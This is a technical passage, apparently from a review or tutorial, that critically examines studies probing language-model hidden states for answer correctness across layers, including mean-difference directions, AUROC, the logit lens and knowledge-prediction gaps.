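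Other experiments do not support a universal best depth. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested ten depths in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B for truthfulness, review sentiment, and whether the model could answer a question correctly. Averaged over these three concepts, the AUROC at 44% of the depth was within 0.004 of the best in every model. Their method adjusts the mean difference for the spread of the hidden states, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show that a layer well outside the range tried by Armstrong and colleagues can work almost as well as any other.

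The most useful layers also depend on the kind of question. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer to tell true statements from false ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for simple statements about the locations of cities were almost perfect in the early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic became accurate in much later layers. A researcher who computes a mean difference should therefore test layers throughout the model for each new type of question.

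### An AUROC is not a share of questions

Armstrong and colleagues also used the contrastive direction to label single question-answer pairs as correct or incorrect. On 1,999 pairs from 500 ARC-Challenge questions, its scores in Qwen 2.5 1.5B had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's own probabilities. The average score was 0.0255 for correct answers and −0.0084 for wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily because each had a standard deviation of about 0.048.

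They then state that the correct answer scored higher than all three alternatives on 69.3% of questions, compared with 33.3% expected at random. This misreads the AUROC, which compares a correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, usually from a different question. Top-1 accuracy measures how often the correct answer scores higher than all three alternatives in the same question, and chance is 25%. The same model's top-1 accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 61.1%.

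If all the scores were independent and normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.693 would correspond to a top-1 accuracy of about 46%. The actual accuracy of 61.1% is considerably higher, which suggests that much of the overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect options comes from shifts shared by all four options of a question. The direction is therefore better at choosing among listed options than at judging an answer alone.

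Their detection figures show how weak that judgement is. With a threshold at zero, the method would flag 56.9% of wrong answers, but also 29.7% of correct ones. Its precision would be 85.2%, compared with 75% for flagging answers at random, because three quarters of the answers in this test were wrong.

### A null result on free-form answers

The method failed when the model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model generate five answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, and used the ARC-Challenge direction to choose among them. The chosen answer was correct 35.3% of the time, slightly less than the 36.0% the model achieved by taking the most likely token at each step. The five answers included a correct one for 46.7% of the questions, so choosing better among them could have raised accuracy.

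They blame the difference in format. The calibration answers were short phrases, whereas the generated answers could be whole sentences, and the hidden state at the end of a long sentence may lie in a different region from the one at the end of a short phrase. They suggest calibrating on answers in the same format as the generated ones but did not test this.

Another possible cause is the source of the wrong answers. In ARC-Challenge, the test's writers chose them, and some may be easy for the model to reject. In TriviaQA, the model produced every wrong answer, so all were at least somewhat plausible to it. A direction that mainly separates plausible from implausible answers would do well on ARC-Challenge but add nothing on TriviaQA. Calibrating on wrong answers that the model generated, in the same format as the test answers, would help distinguish the two explanations.

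### Angles between displacements

The cosine similarity of two vectors measures the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of the angle between two displacements is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the toy case, the displacements from the no-answer state are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 8 and each has a length of √10, so the cosine is 0.8 and the angle is about 37 degrees. The ratio of their lengths is 1, so they differ only in direction.

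The cosine depends on the choice of origin. Hidden states at a given layer often share a large common component, which makes the cosine between them high even for unrelated texts. Subtracting the question-only state removes part of that component. Wang and colleagues use an adjusted cosine in their comparison of benchmarks.

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, a preprint by a single author, measured how displacements for correct and incorrect continuations diverge across layers:

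d⁺ = h(question + correct continuation) − h(question)

d⁻ = h(question + incorrect continuation) − h(question)

For each layer, Marín computed the cosine between d⁺ and d⁻ and the ratio of their lengths, ‖d⁺‖ / ‖d⁻‖. The 300 queries came from transport, medicine and finance. In one example, the query is about which number to dial for an ambulance in the United States, and the continuations are 911 and 999, the British number.

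In Llama 2 13B, the average cosine fell from 1.00 at the input to 0.68 about a third of the way through, then rose to 0.78 at the last layer. The ratio of lengths stayed between 0.97 and 1.00. Mistral 7B reached a cosine of 0.65 halfway through, an angle of about 49 degrees, and StableLM-2 1.6B reached 0.77. A revised version from July 2026 covers seven models, and the six with usable measurements had cosines of 0.65 to 0.80 in the middle layers. Marín concludes that models separate right from wrong answers by rotating the displacements without lengthening either one.

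The two displacements do turn away from each other, but the connection to correctness is weaker. Swapping the correct and incorrect continuations leaves the cosine unchanged, so the cosine shows only that the model represents two texts differently. For the seeds question, the displacements for "human" and "soda can" might be just as far apart as those for "pumpkin" and "soda can", although neither "human" nor "soda can" is correct. Comparing pairs of wrong answers, or random tokens, would show how much rotation to expect from wording alone, but Marín has no random-token control.

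A set of 52 neutral queries, for which the choice between the continuations does not depend on factual knowledge, provides a partial control. Divergence specific to factual processing should be absent there. In Llama 2 13B, the cosine between the hidden states themselves began at 0.99 and fell to 0.49 for queries that required a specific fact and to 0.59 for the neutral ones. Most of the divergence therefore occurred even when the choice did not depend on factual knowledge.

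It is also unclear whether the continuations were single tokens, as Marín describes them, or whole sentences, like the examples in the appendix. In one example, a patient taking warfarin asks about headache medicine, and the two answers differ in much more than correctness. The correct answer recommends acetaminophen and explains that aspirin raises the risk of bleeding, while the incorrect one recommends aspirin and calls it the standard treatment.

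The measurements at the input fit the longer texts better. Before the first layer, a hidden state depends only on its own token, so the states for "911" and "999" should already point in different directions. An average cosine of 1.00 suggests that both texts nearly always ended in the same token, such as a full stop. That would also help explain why the displacements have similar lengths, since both would run from the same question-only state to a state at that same token.

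An average ratio near 1 shows that correct continuations do not systematically produce longer displacements than incorrect ones. The lengths may still differ within each pair, since ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 also average 1.

In the first version, with four models, Marín suggested that the effect appears at around 1.6 billion parameters, because Qwen2 1.5B showed no divergence until the last layer. A simpler explanation is that the measurement failed, since the probe for Qwen2 had only one valid layer. Armstrong and colleagues obtained 61.1% on ARC-Challenge from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a later model of the same size, so a general threshold at 1.6 billion parameters seems unlikely.

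### Principal components

In principal component analysis, the first component is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

variance of v · (h − μ)

where μ is the mean of all the states. The second component maximises the same quantity among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Plotting the first two gives a map on which a researcher can look for clusters of correct and wrong options.

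The method uses no labels, so its components need not correspond to correctness. In *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used it on a game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They sampled 512 responses from Qwen3-8B for each of 204 problems with at least four different solutions. For each response, they averaged the hidden states at layer 32 over the tokens of the final answer. When plotted on the first two components, the answers formed a clear cluster for each solution. Averages over the whole response overlapped heavily, probably because responses to the same problem shared so much of their wording and structure.

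These clusters show *which* solution the model reached. Several clusters can be correct, and a wrong answer could form its own cluster. In the seeds question, a similar plot might separate soda can from the three living things, grouping the options by kind of object and leaving pumpkin next to leaf.

Even if one component did separate correct options from wrong ones, its sign would be arbitrary. A researcher would need at least a few labelled questions to find out which end corresponded to correct options, and a mean difference would use those labels more directly.

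### When a trained probe does better

A mean difference ignores how widely the options spread around their class means. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers that are independent and normally distributed within each class. Correct options average 1 higher on both, and the within-class standard deviation is 3 for the first number and 0.5 for the second. The second number separates the classes better, but the mean difference is (1, 1), which weights both numbers equally. Projecting onto it gives an AUROC of about 0.68. If the classes are equally large, the first principal component points almost entirely along the noisier first number and gives an AUROC of about 0.60.

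Fisher's linear discriminant corrects for the spread. Sadeghi and Becker use a version of it that works with fewer examples than dimensions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

The matrix Σ describes how the hidden states vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls the size of the correction. When λ is very large, w points along the mean difference. In the example, setting λ to zero gives weights of 1/9 and 4, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92. This direction also comes from a formula, so it doesn't need an optimiser. A logistic-regression probe learns the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same spread and there is enough data.

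Sadeghi and Becker computed 13 such directions, plus the mean difference, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The best directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. For truthfulness, they appended TruthfulQA answers to the questions, which is close to scoring answer options separately.

This seems to conflict with what Armstrong and colleagues found. They trained a logistic-regression probe on the same 200 hidden states they used to compute their mean difference (50 questions with four options each), and the two methods' accuracies were within 2.1 points of each other in every comparison. They conclude that the mean difference captures all the information available from 50 questions.

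Two differences between the studies may explain the conflict. The first is the amount of data. With 200 states in 1,536 or more dimensions, a probe can learn little about which dimensions are noisy, so it has little advantage. Sadeghi and Becker used 1,000 reviews to estimate the sentiment directions. The comparison by Armstrong and colleagues therefore shows that training adds little with 50 questions, but not what a probe could do with 1,000.

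The measure of success also differs. Armstrong and colleagues compared options within a question, while AUROC also compares options from different questions. Suppose that the first number in the example above varies widely because of the question's topic, which shifts it equally for all four options. This shift cancels out when the four are compared with each other, so the mean difference can rank them well despite its low AUROC. The gap between 46% and 61.1% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B suggests something like this happens in real models.

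A mean difference is therefore reasonable when a researcher has a few dozen labelled questions and only needs to rank the options within each one. With several hundred questions or more, or when one threshold has to work across questions, a trained probe or an adjusted direction is likely to do better. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that logistic regression can separate two groups better than a mean difference when the line between their means is not the best direction. Computing both the mean difference and a trained probe takes almost no compute once the hidden states are stored.

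Armstrong and colleagues argue that a mean difference is also safer, because a trained probe can overfit to spurious features and a mean cannot. A mean has no flexibility to fit individual examples, but it includes every feature that differs on average between the correct and wrong options in the calibration set. If the correct options are longer, for instance, and the hidden states reflect length, then length becomes part of the direction. With 50 questions, some of these average differences will also be due to chance. A permutation test that shuffles the labels within each calibration question would show what accuracy such chance differences can produce.

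The mean difference can be better for changing a model's behaviour than a direction that detects truthfulness more accurately. When Sadeghi and Becker added directions to the models' hidden states, the best direction for detecting truthfulness shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did, at the same level of disruption to unrelated text. The mean difference is therefore worth testing for interventions, even if a trained probe is better at telling the options apart.

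## Reading the results across layers

Suppose a researcher trains a four-way probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, reading the last token before the answer, and tests it on 1,000 questions. These are invented results for some of the layers:

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 25% | 29% | 33% | 58% | 74% | 73% | 68% | 66% |

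The onset is the point from which accuracy stays clearly above chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error at chance is 1.4 points, so 29% at layer 10 is clearly above chance. With 200 questions, it is 3.1 points, and the same 29% could easily be luck, so the researcher would place the onset nearer layer 12. A larger test set can therefore give an earlier onset for the same model.

Accuracy then rises steeply to its highest value, 74%, at layer 20. Accuracy at layer 24 is only one point lower, so it is safer to describe a plateau from about layer 20 to layer 24 than a peak at layer 20. The fall to 66% at the last layer is too large to be noise.

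The rise in a depth curve is usually more informative than the exact position of its peak. A steep rise means that useful content reached the probed token, in linear form, at those layers. The model may have computed that content in an earlier layer and at another token, because attention at layer 16, for example, can copy whatever earlier tokens held after layer 15.

### Knowledge questions and reasoning questions

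The shape of the curve depends heavily on the kind of question. Wang and colleagues probed the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B on four benchmarks: BioMixQA (306 biomedical questions), SciQ (1,000 science questions), LogiQA (651 logic questions from civil service exams) and MathQA (2,985 mathematical word problems). They trained a logistic-regression probe at every layer on the last token before the answer and averaged its held-out accuracy over five folds. They compared this with the accuracy of always guessing the most common letter, which is 28% on LogiQA and 24% on MathQA, whose questions have five options.

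On BioMixQA and SciQ, accuracy rose through the middle and late layers in all three models. On LogiQA and MathQA, the curves for Llama and OLMo stayed nearly flat, with peaks between 29% and 34%. Qwen's curves on these two benchmarks rose above the baseline around layer 20 of 28 and peaked at 46% on LogiQA and 35% on MathQA.

The "nearly flat" results on LogiQA and MathQA support different conclusions. On LogiQA, the standard error at the baseline is about 1.8 points, and picking the best of 32 layers could add almost 4 points by luck, so a peak of 29% or even 32% is no evidence of a signal. MathQA has far more questions. If Wang and colleagues probed all of them, the standard error is 0.8 points, and even a peak of 29% is too far above 24% to be luck. Llama and OLMo therefore seem to hold a little linearly decodable information about MathQA answers before they start to reply.

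The contrast between knowledge and reasoning is also uneven across benchmarks. Qwen's best probe beat the baseline by 69 points on SciQ and 22 on BioMixQA, compared with 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA. BioMixQA has only 306 questions, so the 4-point difference between it and LogiQA is within the margin of error. Most of the contrast in Qwen therefore comes from SciQ, an easy benchmark on which the model's own answers are 94.7% correct.

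Wang and colleagues used different prompts for knowledge and reasoning questions. The knowledge prompt asked only for a letter. The reasoning prompt asked the model to put its thinking and its answer between markers, then supplied an empty thinking section and opened the answer section. To check whether this difference caused the contrast in results, they ran all four benchmarks with both prompts. Averaged over the three models, BioMixQA and SciQ had higher peaks than LogiQA and MathQA with either prompt. The longer prompt drew some of the last token's attention to the instructions, but the share going to the question and options hardly changed. The prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the whole contrast, although two prompts are a small sample.

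### Why a flat curve does not show ignorance

Many word problems take several steps, but neither prompt let the model write them out. The probe reads a hidden state that the model computes in a single pass, before it writes anything. A model can know that time is distance divided by speed, and be able to do the division, without having the result by the end of the prompt.

The models' scores on MathQA support this explanation. Llama answered 54.2% of the questions correctly under standard prompting and 69.5% when prompted to reason step by step. Qwen's score rose from 38.6% to 83.3%. A probe that recovers 35% of the answers from Qwen at the end of the question therefore misses most of what Qwen can work out. The probe measures how much of the answer is available at that point, so it is a poor test of whether the model can solve the problem.

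LogiQA needs a different explanation, because step-by-step prompting barely helped there. Llama scored 41.9% without it and 42.1% with it, and Qwen scored 53.8% and 54.2%. The curves are low partly because the models find these questions hard. But the probes did worse than the models, reaching no more than 34% for Llama and 46% for Qwen. When a model replies with a letter straight away, its output step computes that letter linearly from the normalised final state, so some linear classifier must do as well as the model. Training may not have found that classifier because five-fold cross-validation on 651 questions leaves only about 520 for training, and each of Llama's hidden states has 4,096 numbers. The models' scores also came from a separate evaluation with different prompts, which could explain some of the gap.

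Wang and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that reasoning information is absent. An obvious next step is to probe the hidden state after the model has written out its reasoning, but the text will often have stated the answer by then, so detecting it would prove little.

### How similar right and wrong completions are

Wang and colleagues also compared the models' hidden states for each question with a correct and with a wrong answer appended. For the last token's states, h⁺ and h⁻, they computed

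adjusted similarity = cos(h⁺, h⁻) − average of cos(h_i, h_j)

Subtracting the average cosine between random pairs of completions from the same benchmark removes the similarity that even unrelated texts share. Suppose the cosine between a right and a wrong completion is 0.95 at layer 10, where random pairs average 0.90, and 0.70 at layer 25, where random pairs average 0.40. The adjusted values are 0.05 and 0.30, so relative to unrelated completions, the two answers are more alike at layer 25, even though their raw cosine is lower there.

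Adjusted similarity was generally lower on BioMixQA and SciQ than on LogiQA and MathQA, which means the models represented right and wrong answers more differently on the knowledge benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may come from how people write the wrong options. Wrong options in a biology question usually name different things, whereas those in a logic or maths question are often close to the right answer and worded similarly.

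Another of their results fits this explanation. The four benchmarks differed most in the early layers, where the model has done little processing and the state of the last token still depends mainly on which token it is. If the differences came from how the model evaluates the answers, they should grow with depth. Adjusted similarity, like the angles Marín measured, cannot show which of the two answers the model favours.

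The same suspicion applies to early layers in general. Wang and colleagues measured the share of near-zero values in the last token's hidden state in the first four layers of Qwen 2.5 7B, and ranked 24 benchmarks by that share. Adjusting for prompt length barely changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.92). Ending every prompt with the same word, "Answer:", reduced the differences between benchmarks and cut the correlation with the original ranking to 0.37. Much of the apparent difference between tasks therefore came from how the prompts ended. Researchers comparing early-layer results across datasets should first make sure that the probe reads the same token in all of them.

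### The logit lens

A probe is one way to see what an intermediate layer holds. Another is to apply the model's own output step early. The logit lens does this by applying the output matrix W_U to the hidden state after any layer l:

scores = W_U · LN(h_l,T)

The name comes from "logits", the usual term for these scores before the softmax. Wiegreffe and colleagues call the method vocabulary projection. It needs no labels or training, and at the last layer it gives exactly the model's prediction.

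The logit lens and a probe can disagree at the same layer. In a toy model with two numbers per hidden state and no normalisation, let the output weights be (0, 2) for the letter B and (0, −2) for D. At layer 15, the state is (1.5, 0) when B is correct and (−1.5, 0) when D is correct. The lens gives both letters a score of 0 in both cases, because the output weights multiply the first number by 0 and the second number is 0. A probe with weights (1, 0) separates the two cases. By layer 28, the states have become (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5), and the lens gives B a score of 3 when B is correct and −3 when D is correct. Someone who used only the lens would conclude that the answer appeared after layer 15, although the first number already encoded it at that layer.

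Wiegreffe and colleagues found such a delay in Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers. Their prompts had three solved examples, and they analysed only questions that the model answered correctly. To find where the model chooses a letter, they ran the same question with the options in two orders, so that the correct letter changed, and copied the last token's hidden state from one run into the other. Copying it at layer 24 changed the predicted letter, but copying it at earlier layers did not. Yet under the logit lens, the score of the chosen letter rose most at layers 26 and 29. They hypothesise that the model needs a couple of layers to turn an encoded choice into a high score for a particular token.

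Under the logit lens, a letter's score can rise without the model favoring that letter over the others, because all four letters may become more likely once the model starts to predict a letter as the reply. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore also plotted the gap between the chosen letter and the next-best one. They looked at raw scores as well as probabilities because a layer that suppresses a wrong letter visibly lowers that letter's raw score, even if its probability is already close to zero.

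The lens has a narrower use than a probe for assessing knowledge. It shows the layers at which the model's reply becomes readable as output tokens, but it cannot detect a correct answer that the model holds in another form. A flat line in the middle layers is therefore no evidence that the model lacks the answer.

### Separable early, aligned late

The same order appears in tasks without lettered options. In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B label film reviews as positive or negative, sort news stories into four topics, and sort questions into six types, with solved examples at the start of each prompt. At every layer, they measured separability (the accuracy of a logistic-regression probe for the class) and alignment (the cosine between the hidden state and the correct label's row of the output matrix). On all three datasets,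 separability peaked in the early to middle layers, while alignment rose sharply only in the final ones.

Choraria and colleagues were replicating an earlier study, *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho, Zhong and Inoue, 39th NeurIPS conference). They took the two measures from that paper and report that it had found the same two phases, in which classes form clusters in the early to middle layers and the hidden states turn towards the specific label later.

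A second analysis by Choraria and colleagues used the logit lens to count how many tokens were effectively in competition at each layer. Without solved examples, the probabilities stayed spread over much of the vocabulary, but with them, the competition narrowed in the later layers to roughly the set of permitted labels. The alignment measure could therefore mislead, because a hidden state that moves towards both "positive" and "negative" becomes more aligned with the correct label without favouring it. Alignment with the wrong labels needs to be measured for comparison.

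Their result also applies only partly to answer options. Words such as "dreadful" directly reveal the class of a film review, so a probe can pick them up early, whereas picking "pumpkin" requires a fact from outside the prompt. Answer options should therefore become separable later than sentiment does, and on SciQ they did so in the middle and late layers. The gap between the probe and the logit lens does carry over. It is ordinary for a probe to succeed at layer 15 while the logit lens shows nothing until layer 26, and this gives no reason to think that the model is withholding an answer.

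### Curves that peak before the last layer

The best layer to probe is often earlier than the last, so later layers don't always make the answer clearer. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, trained probes on 21 models and two retrieval tasks. Accuracy peaked before the last layer in all 42 combinations, and in 35 of them the peak lay between one third and two thirds of the way through the model.

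Their probes read the last token of the prompt and predicted where the relevant text was, not which answer was correct. In one task, the prompt held 35 pairs of keys and values, and the probe predicted which of 11 possible places the requested pair occupied. In the other, the prompt held a list of 13 documents, and the probe predicted which of seven positions held the one with the answer. Only six of the models were transformers. Nine were state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to each earlier token, and six combined the two designs. Among the transformers, 9 of 12 peaks fell in the middle third of the layers.

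The size of the fall varied enormously, even within one model:

| Transformer | Task | Best layer | Accuracy there | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Key-value pairs | 10 of 32 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Documents | 15 of 32 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Key-value pairs | 15 of 32 | 99.8% | 85.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Documents | 11 of 32 | 63.9% | 45.1% |
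| Qwen 2.5 32B | Documents | 55 of 64 | 82.0% | 77.0% |

In the first row, "peak at layer 10" is misleading because the curve is nearly flat from there to the last layer. In the second row, the same model loses almost 24 points.

Such losses don't seem to come from hidden states becoming more alike in late layers. Hoang and colleagues measured this with effective rank, which reflects how many directions the tokens of a prompt spread across. Averaged over seven datasets, Llama's last layer kept 89.5% of its highest effective rank, so there was little loss of variety to explain the 24-point loss. The probe also relies on differences in the last token between prompts, which effective rank doesn't measure because it compares tokens within one prompt.

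*StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B and GLM-4 9B each question twice, once asking for the correct option and once asking for the incorrect ones, and added the same new, untrained token to the end of both prompts. In Qwen, that token's hidden states for the two instructions were mixed together in the early layers, clearly separate in the middle, and less separate near the end. When the researchers shuffled the instruction labels ten times, separation stayed low at every layer, so the pattern did not come from the method of analysis.

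In this experiment, though, the states separate by instruction, not by whether an option is right or wrong. They overlap in the early layers because both prompts end in the same token, whose states can differ only once attention has brought in the wording of the instruction. It is unclear whether the separation declines in the late layers of both models. Gao and colleagues selected the layers with the strongest separation, which were 11 to 20 in Qwen but 21 to 40 in GLM-4 9B, where layer 40 is the last.

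Gao and colleagues then swapped the added token's states between the two prompts across the selected layers. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 points in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and instruction, which suggests that these states affect the answers. For GLM-4 9B, however, the swap included the last layer, from which the model predicts the first token of its reply. Replacing that state was bound to change the output, so the result provides little evidence about this model's middle layers.

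### What a peak can mean

The simplest reading is that the model computes the content at about the layer where the curve peaks. The rise just before the peak is better evidence for this than the peak itself. A plateau after the peak also fits this reading better than a fall, because content stays in the residual stream unless later layers change it. Even if the curve rises and then plateaus, attention may have copied the content from another token instead of the model computing it at that layer.

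A fall in accuracy can mean that the content has moved to a different token, as Wong and colleagues suggested for the decline at the end of the option list. Probing other tokens at the same depth can test this. If accuracy falls at the line break while it rises near "Answer:", it is reasonable to guess that the content moved, but this does not prove it.

The probe's AUROC may also fall in later layers because the content stays at the same token but in a form that the probe reads less well. A change of direction alone cannot cause this, because each layer has its own probe, which learns the new direction. Either the new form must be nonlinear or other content must obscure the old one. For example, suppose the means of correct and wrong options differ by 2 along some direction at layer 20, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The AUROC is 0.92. Later layers then add unrelated content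 along the same direction with a standard deviation of 3. The difference stays at 2, but the AUROC drops to 0.67, unless the probe can find the unrelated content elsewhere in the hidden state and subtract it.

Late layers at the last token also encode information for the model's reply. If the model is about to answer D to the seeds question, a strong signal for D can obscure a weaker one for B. A nonlinear probe at the late layers would show whether a linear one misses information there, and the logit lens would show whether the curve falls where the reply appears. Without such checks, the curve shows only that this probe, at this token, reads the label best at layer 20, which doesn't establish that the knowledge is located there.

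### Comparing layers between models

Layer 20 is 71% of the way through Llama 3.2 3B, 63% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B and 56% of the way through Qwen3 8B. Some researchers also count the word embeddings as layer 0, while others start from 0 at the first decoder layer, so the same label can refer to neighbouring layers in two papers.

Hoang and colleagues divide the layer number by the total number of layers to put the curves on the same scale, but separately trained models need not do the same work at the same relative depth. GPT-Neo 2.7B, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.1 8B all have 32 layers, yet their probes peaked at layers 13, 11 and 15 on the document task and at layers 16, 15 and 10 on the key-value task. Llama's peak went from the latest of the three to the earliest, although its key-value curve is near-perfect, which makes the exact layer of that peak almost arbitrary. Wiegreffe and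 colleagues found that the layers that matter for choosing a letter differ between models and shift with the number of solved examples in the prompt, but stay largely the same across datasets within one model.

Comparisons within a model are safer than comparisons between models, provided the prompt format and the probed token stay fixed. Between models, the order of events is more comparable than the layer numbers. For example, Wong and colleagues' two models have 28 and 36 layers, but in both, the winning option's position became decodable before its letter.

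## Comparing the probe with the model's own answers

In the invented depth curve for Llama 3.1 8B, the probe picked the correct option on 74% of questions at layer 20. A researcher has to compare that figure with the model's own accuracy on the same questions to find out whether the hidden states contain more knowledge than the model's answers show. If the model answers 60% of them correctly, the probe is 14 percentage points ahead. Park and colleagues call this kind of discrepancy the knowledge-prediction gap.

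The 14 points are a net figure:

gap = share that only the probe gets right − share that only the model gets right

If the probe is right and the model wrong on 14% of questions, and the reverse never happens, the probe's accuracy is 14 percentage points higher. The difference is also 14 points if only the probe is right on 25% of questions and only the model is right on 11%, but the probe then recovers far more answers that the model didn't use.

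### Agreement and divergence

Park and colleagues therefore add two other measures. Agreement is the share of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model choose the same option. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities they give to all the options:

KL(p_M ‖ p_K) = Σ p_M(i) · ln [p_M(i) / p_K(i)]

Here p_M(i) is the model's probability for option i and p_K(i) is the probe's. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

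In the seeds example, the four-way probe gave A to D probabilities of 0.15, 0.49, 0.07 and 0.29. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.70, and so answers D. It disagrees with the probe, which favors B, and the divergence is 0.37. If the model instead gives B a probability of 0.97 and each other letter 0.01, it agrees with the probe and is right, but the divergence rises to 0.58 because the model is much more confident than the probe.

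Published results for Qwen 2.5 7B show a similar pattern. Agreement was 95.9% on MMLU's social science questions and only 69.6% on a set of algorithmic puzzles, but divergence was almost the same (0.72 and 0.70). Divergence is therefore a poor guide to whether a model fails to use an answer it holds.

A different weakness of agreement is that a bad probe lowers it. A probe that guesses at random among four options agrees with the model about 25% of the time, even though it shows nothing about what the model knows. Low agreement is evidence of unused knowledge only if the probe is also more accurate than the model.

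### Where the probe beats the model

Park and colleagues trained their probes on the last token before the answer in a lettered prompt, although some of their prompts used numbers or other labels instead of letters. They considered only layers where the prediction probe was more than 85% accurate on validation questions, and chose the one with the best knowledge probe. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-tuned:

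| Benchmark | Options | Qwen: model | Qwen: probe's gain | Qwen: agreement | Llama: model | Llama: probe's gain | Llama: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 47.8% | +2.5 | 60.3% | 32.6% | +4.1 | 53.7% |
| BBH, algorithmic | 4 | 51.0% | +4.4 | 69.6% | 45.1% | +5.5 | 62.1% |
| BBH, language | 4 | 61.1% | +5.1 | 69.8% | 59.6% | +3.9 | 73.9% |
| MMLU, humanities | 4 | 59.9% | +2.6 | 78.5% | 58.6% | +3.4 | 77.9% |
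| MMLU, social sciences | 4 | 78.8% | +0.2 | 95.9% | 74.0% | −0.6 | 90.5% |
| MMLU, STEM | 4 | 65.2% | +0.2 | 89.7% | 54.7% | +0.2 | 91.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 3 | 90.9% | 0.0 | 98.5% | 85.0% | +0.2 | 98.0% |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 72.3% | −0.3 | 89.8% | 75.7% | 0.0 | 96.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 4 | 58.8% | +21.3 | 61.8% | 56.7% | +19.6 | 62.1% |
| BBQ, age | 3 | 83.2% | +9.3 | 84.0% | 59.9% | +29.3 | 59.2% |
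| BBQ, religion | 3 | 79.6% | +0.7 | 98.5% | 67.6% | +10.6 | 79.1% |

BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, PubMedQA contains questions about biomedical research, and BBQ tests for social bias.

In four of the 22 comparisons, the knowledge probe is no more accurate than the model, and in several others its advantage is too small to matter, although the paper describes the probes as consistently more accurate. On MMLU STEM, ARC-Challenge and PubMedQA, the probe gets no more answers right than the model does. It is clearly more accurate on TruthfulQA and, mostly for Llama, on BBQ. On TruthfulQA, it outperforms Llama and three other models, beating Mistral 7B by 28.8 points, Qwen3 4B by 22.2 and Qwen3 14B by 14.2.

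About half of the BBQ questions do not give enough information to choose a person, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option on only 13–27% of questions, depending on the subset, while the knowledge probes chose it on 38–51%. Park and colleagues suggest that the model tends to give a definite answer even though its hidden states encode the correct option. That could be true, but a probe can also learn from the answer key that "undetermined" is often correct.

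The choice of prompt also affects the gap. Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats for each benchmark and kept the one for which the model spread its choices most evenly over the options. They also presented each question with its options in several orders. These are good ways to reduce bias towards a particular position, but the format with the most even choices need not be the most accurate. Llama scored 32.6% on GSM8K, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and a prompt chosen for accuracy might have narrowed the probe's lead.

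### What happens on the model's errors

The table doesn't report results separately for the questions that the model gets wrong, but its figures limit what they can be.

On TruthfulQA, Qwen was right on 58.8% of the test prompts and the probe on 80.1%, and they chose different options on 38.2%. The probe was right and Qwen wrong on at least 21.3% of prompts, which is the difference in accuracy. The figure is at most 29.8%, because the prompts that only one of them got right can't total more than the 38.2% on which they differed. Since Qwen was wrong on 41.2% of prompts, the probe found the correct option on between 52% and 72% of Qwen's errors.

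The same calculation for MMLU STEM gives a very different result. Qwen was wrong on 34.8% of the prompts, and the probe corrected at most 15% of those errors. On at least 70% of the errors, the probe predicted the same wrong option as the model, even though it was trained on the correct letters. Reading off the model's choice was apparently the easiest way for the probe to predict the correct letter, so this knowledge probe was close to a prediction probe.

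The model may therefore know more than its answers show, even when the gap is zero. By the last token, the model's own choice may be so easy to decode that the probe learns little else. A probe that reads each option at an earlier token might find more of what the model knows.

On GSM8K, the probe was 2.5 points more accurate than Qwen's own answers and chose a different option on 39.7% of prompts. These figures are consistent with the probe correcting anywhere from 5% to 40% of the model's errors, while choosing at random among the three options the model rejected would correct about a third. Park and colleagues count GSM8K among the benchmarks with the largest gaps because the probe and the model often disagree, but two unreliable guessers would disagree just as often. Reporting how often both are right, only the probe is right, only the model is right, and neither is right would show what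 share of the model's errors the probe corrects, without further experiments.

### The angle between the two probes

On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of Llama's knowledge probe rose steadily across layers and then levelled off, overtaking the model's own accuracy in the middle layers. The prediction probe was less accurate at first, then improved sharply and usually exceeded 90% in the late layers. Linear probes could therefore decode both signals from the same hidden states, and Park and colleagues asked how the directions carrying them are related.

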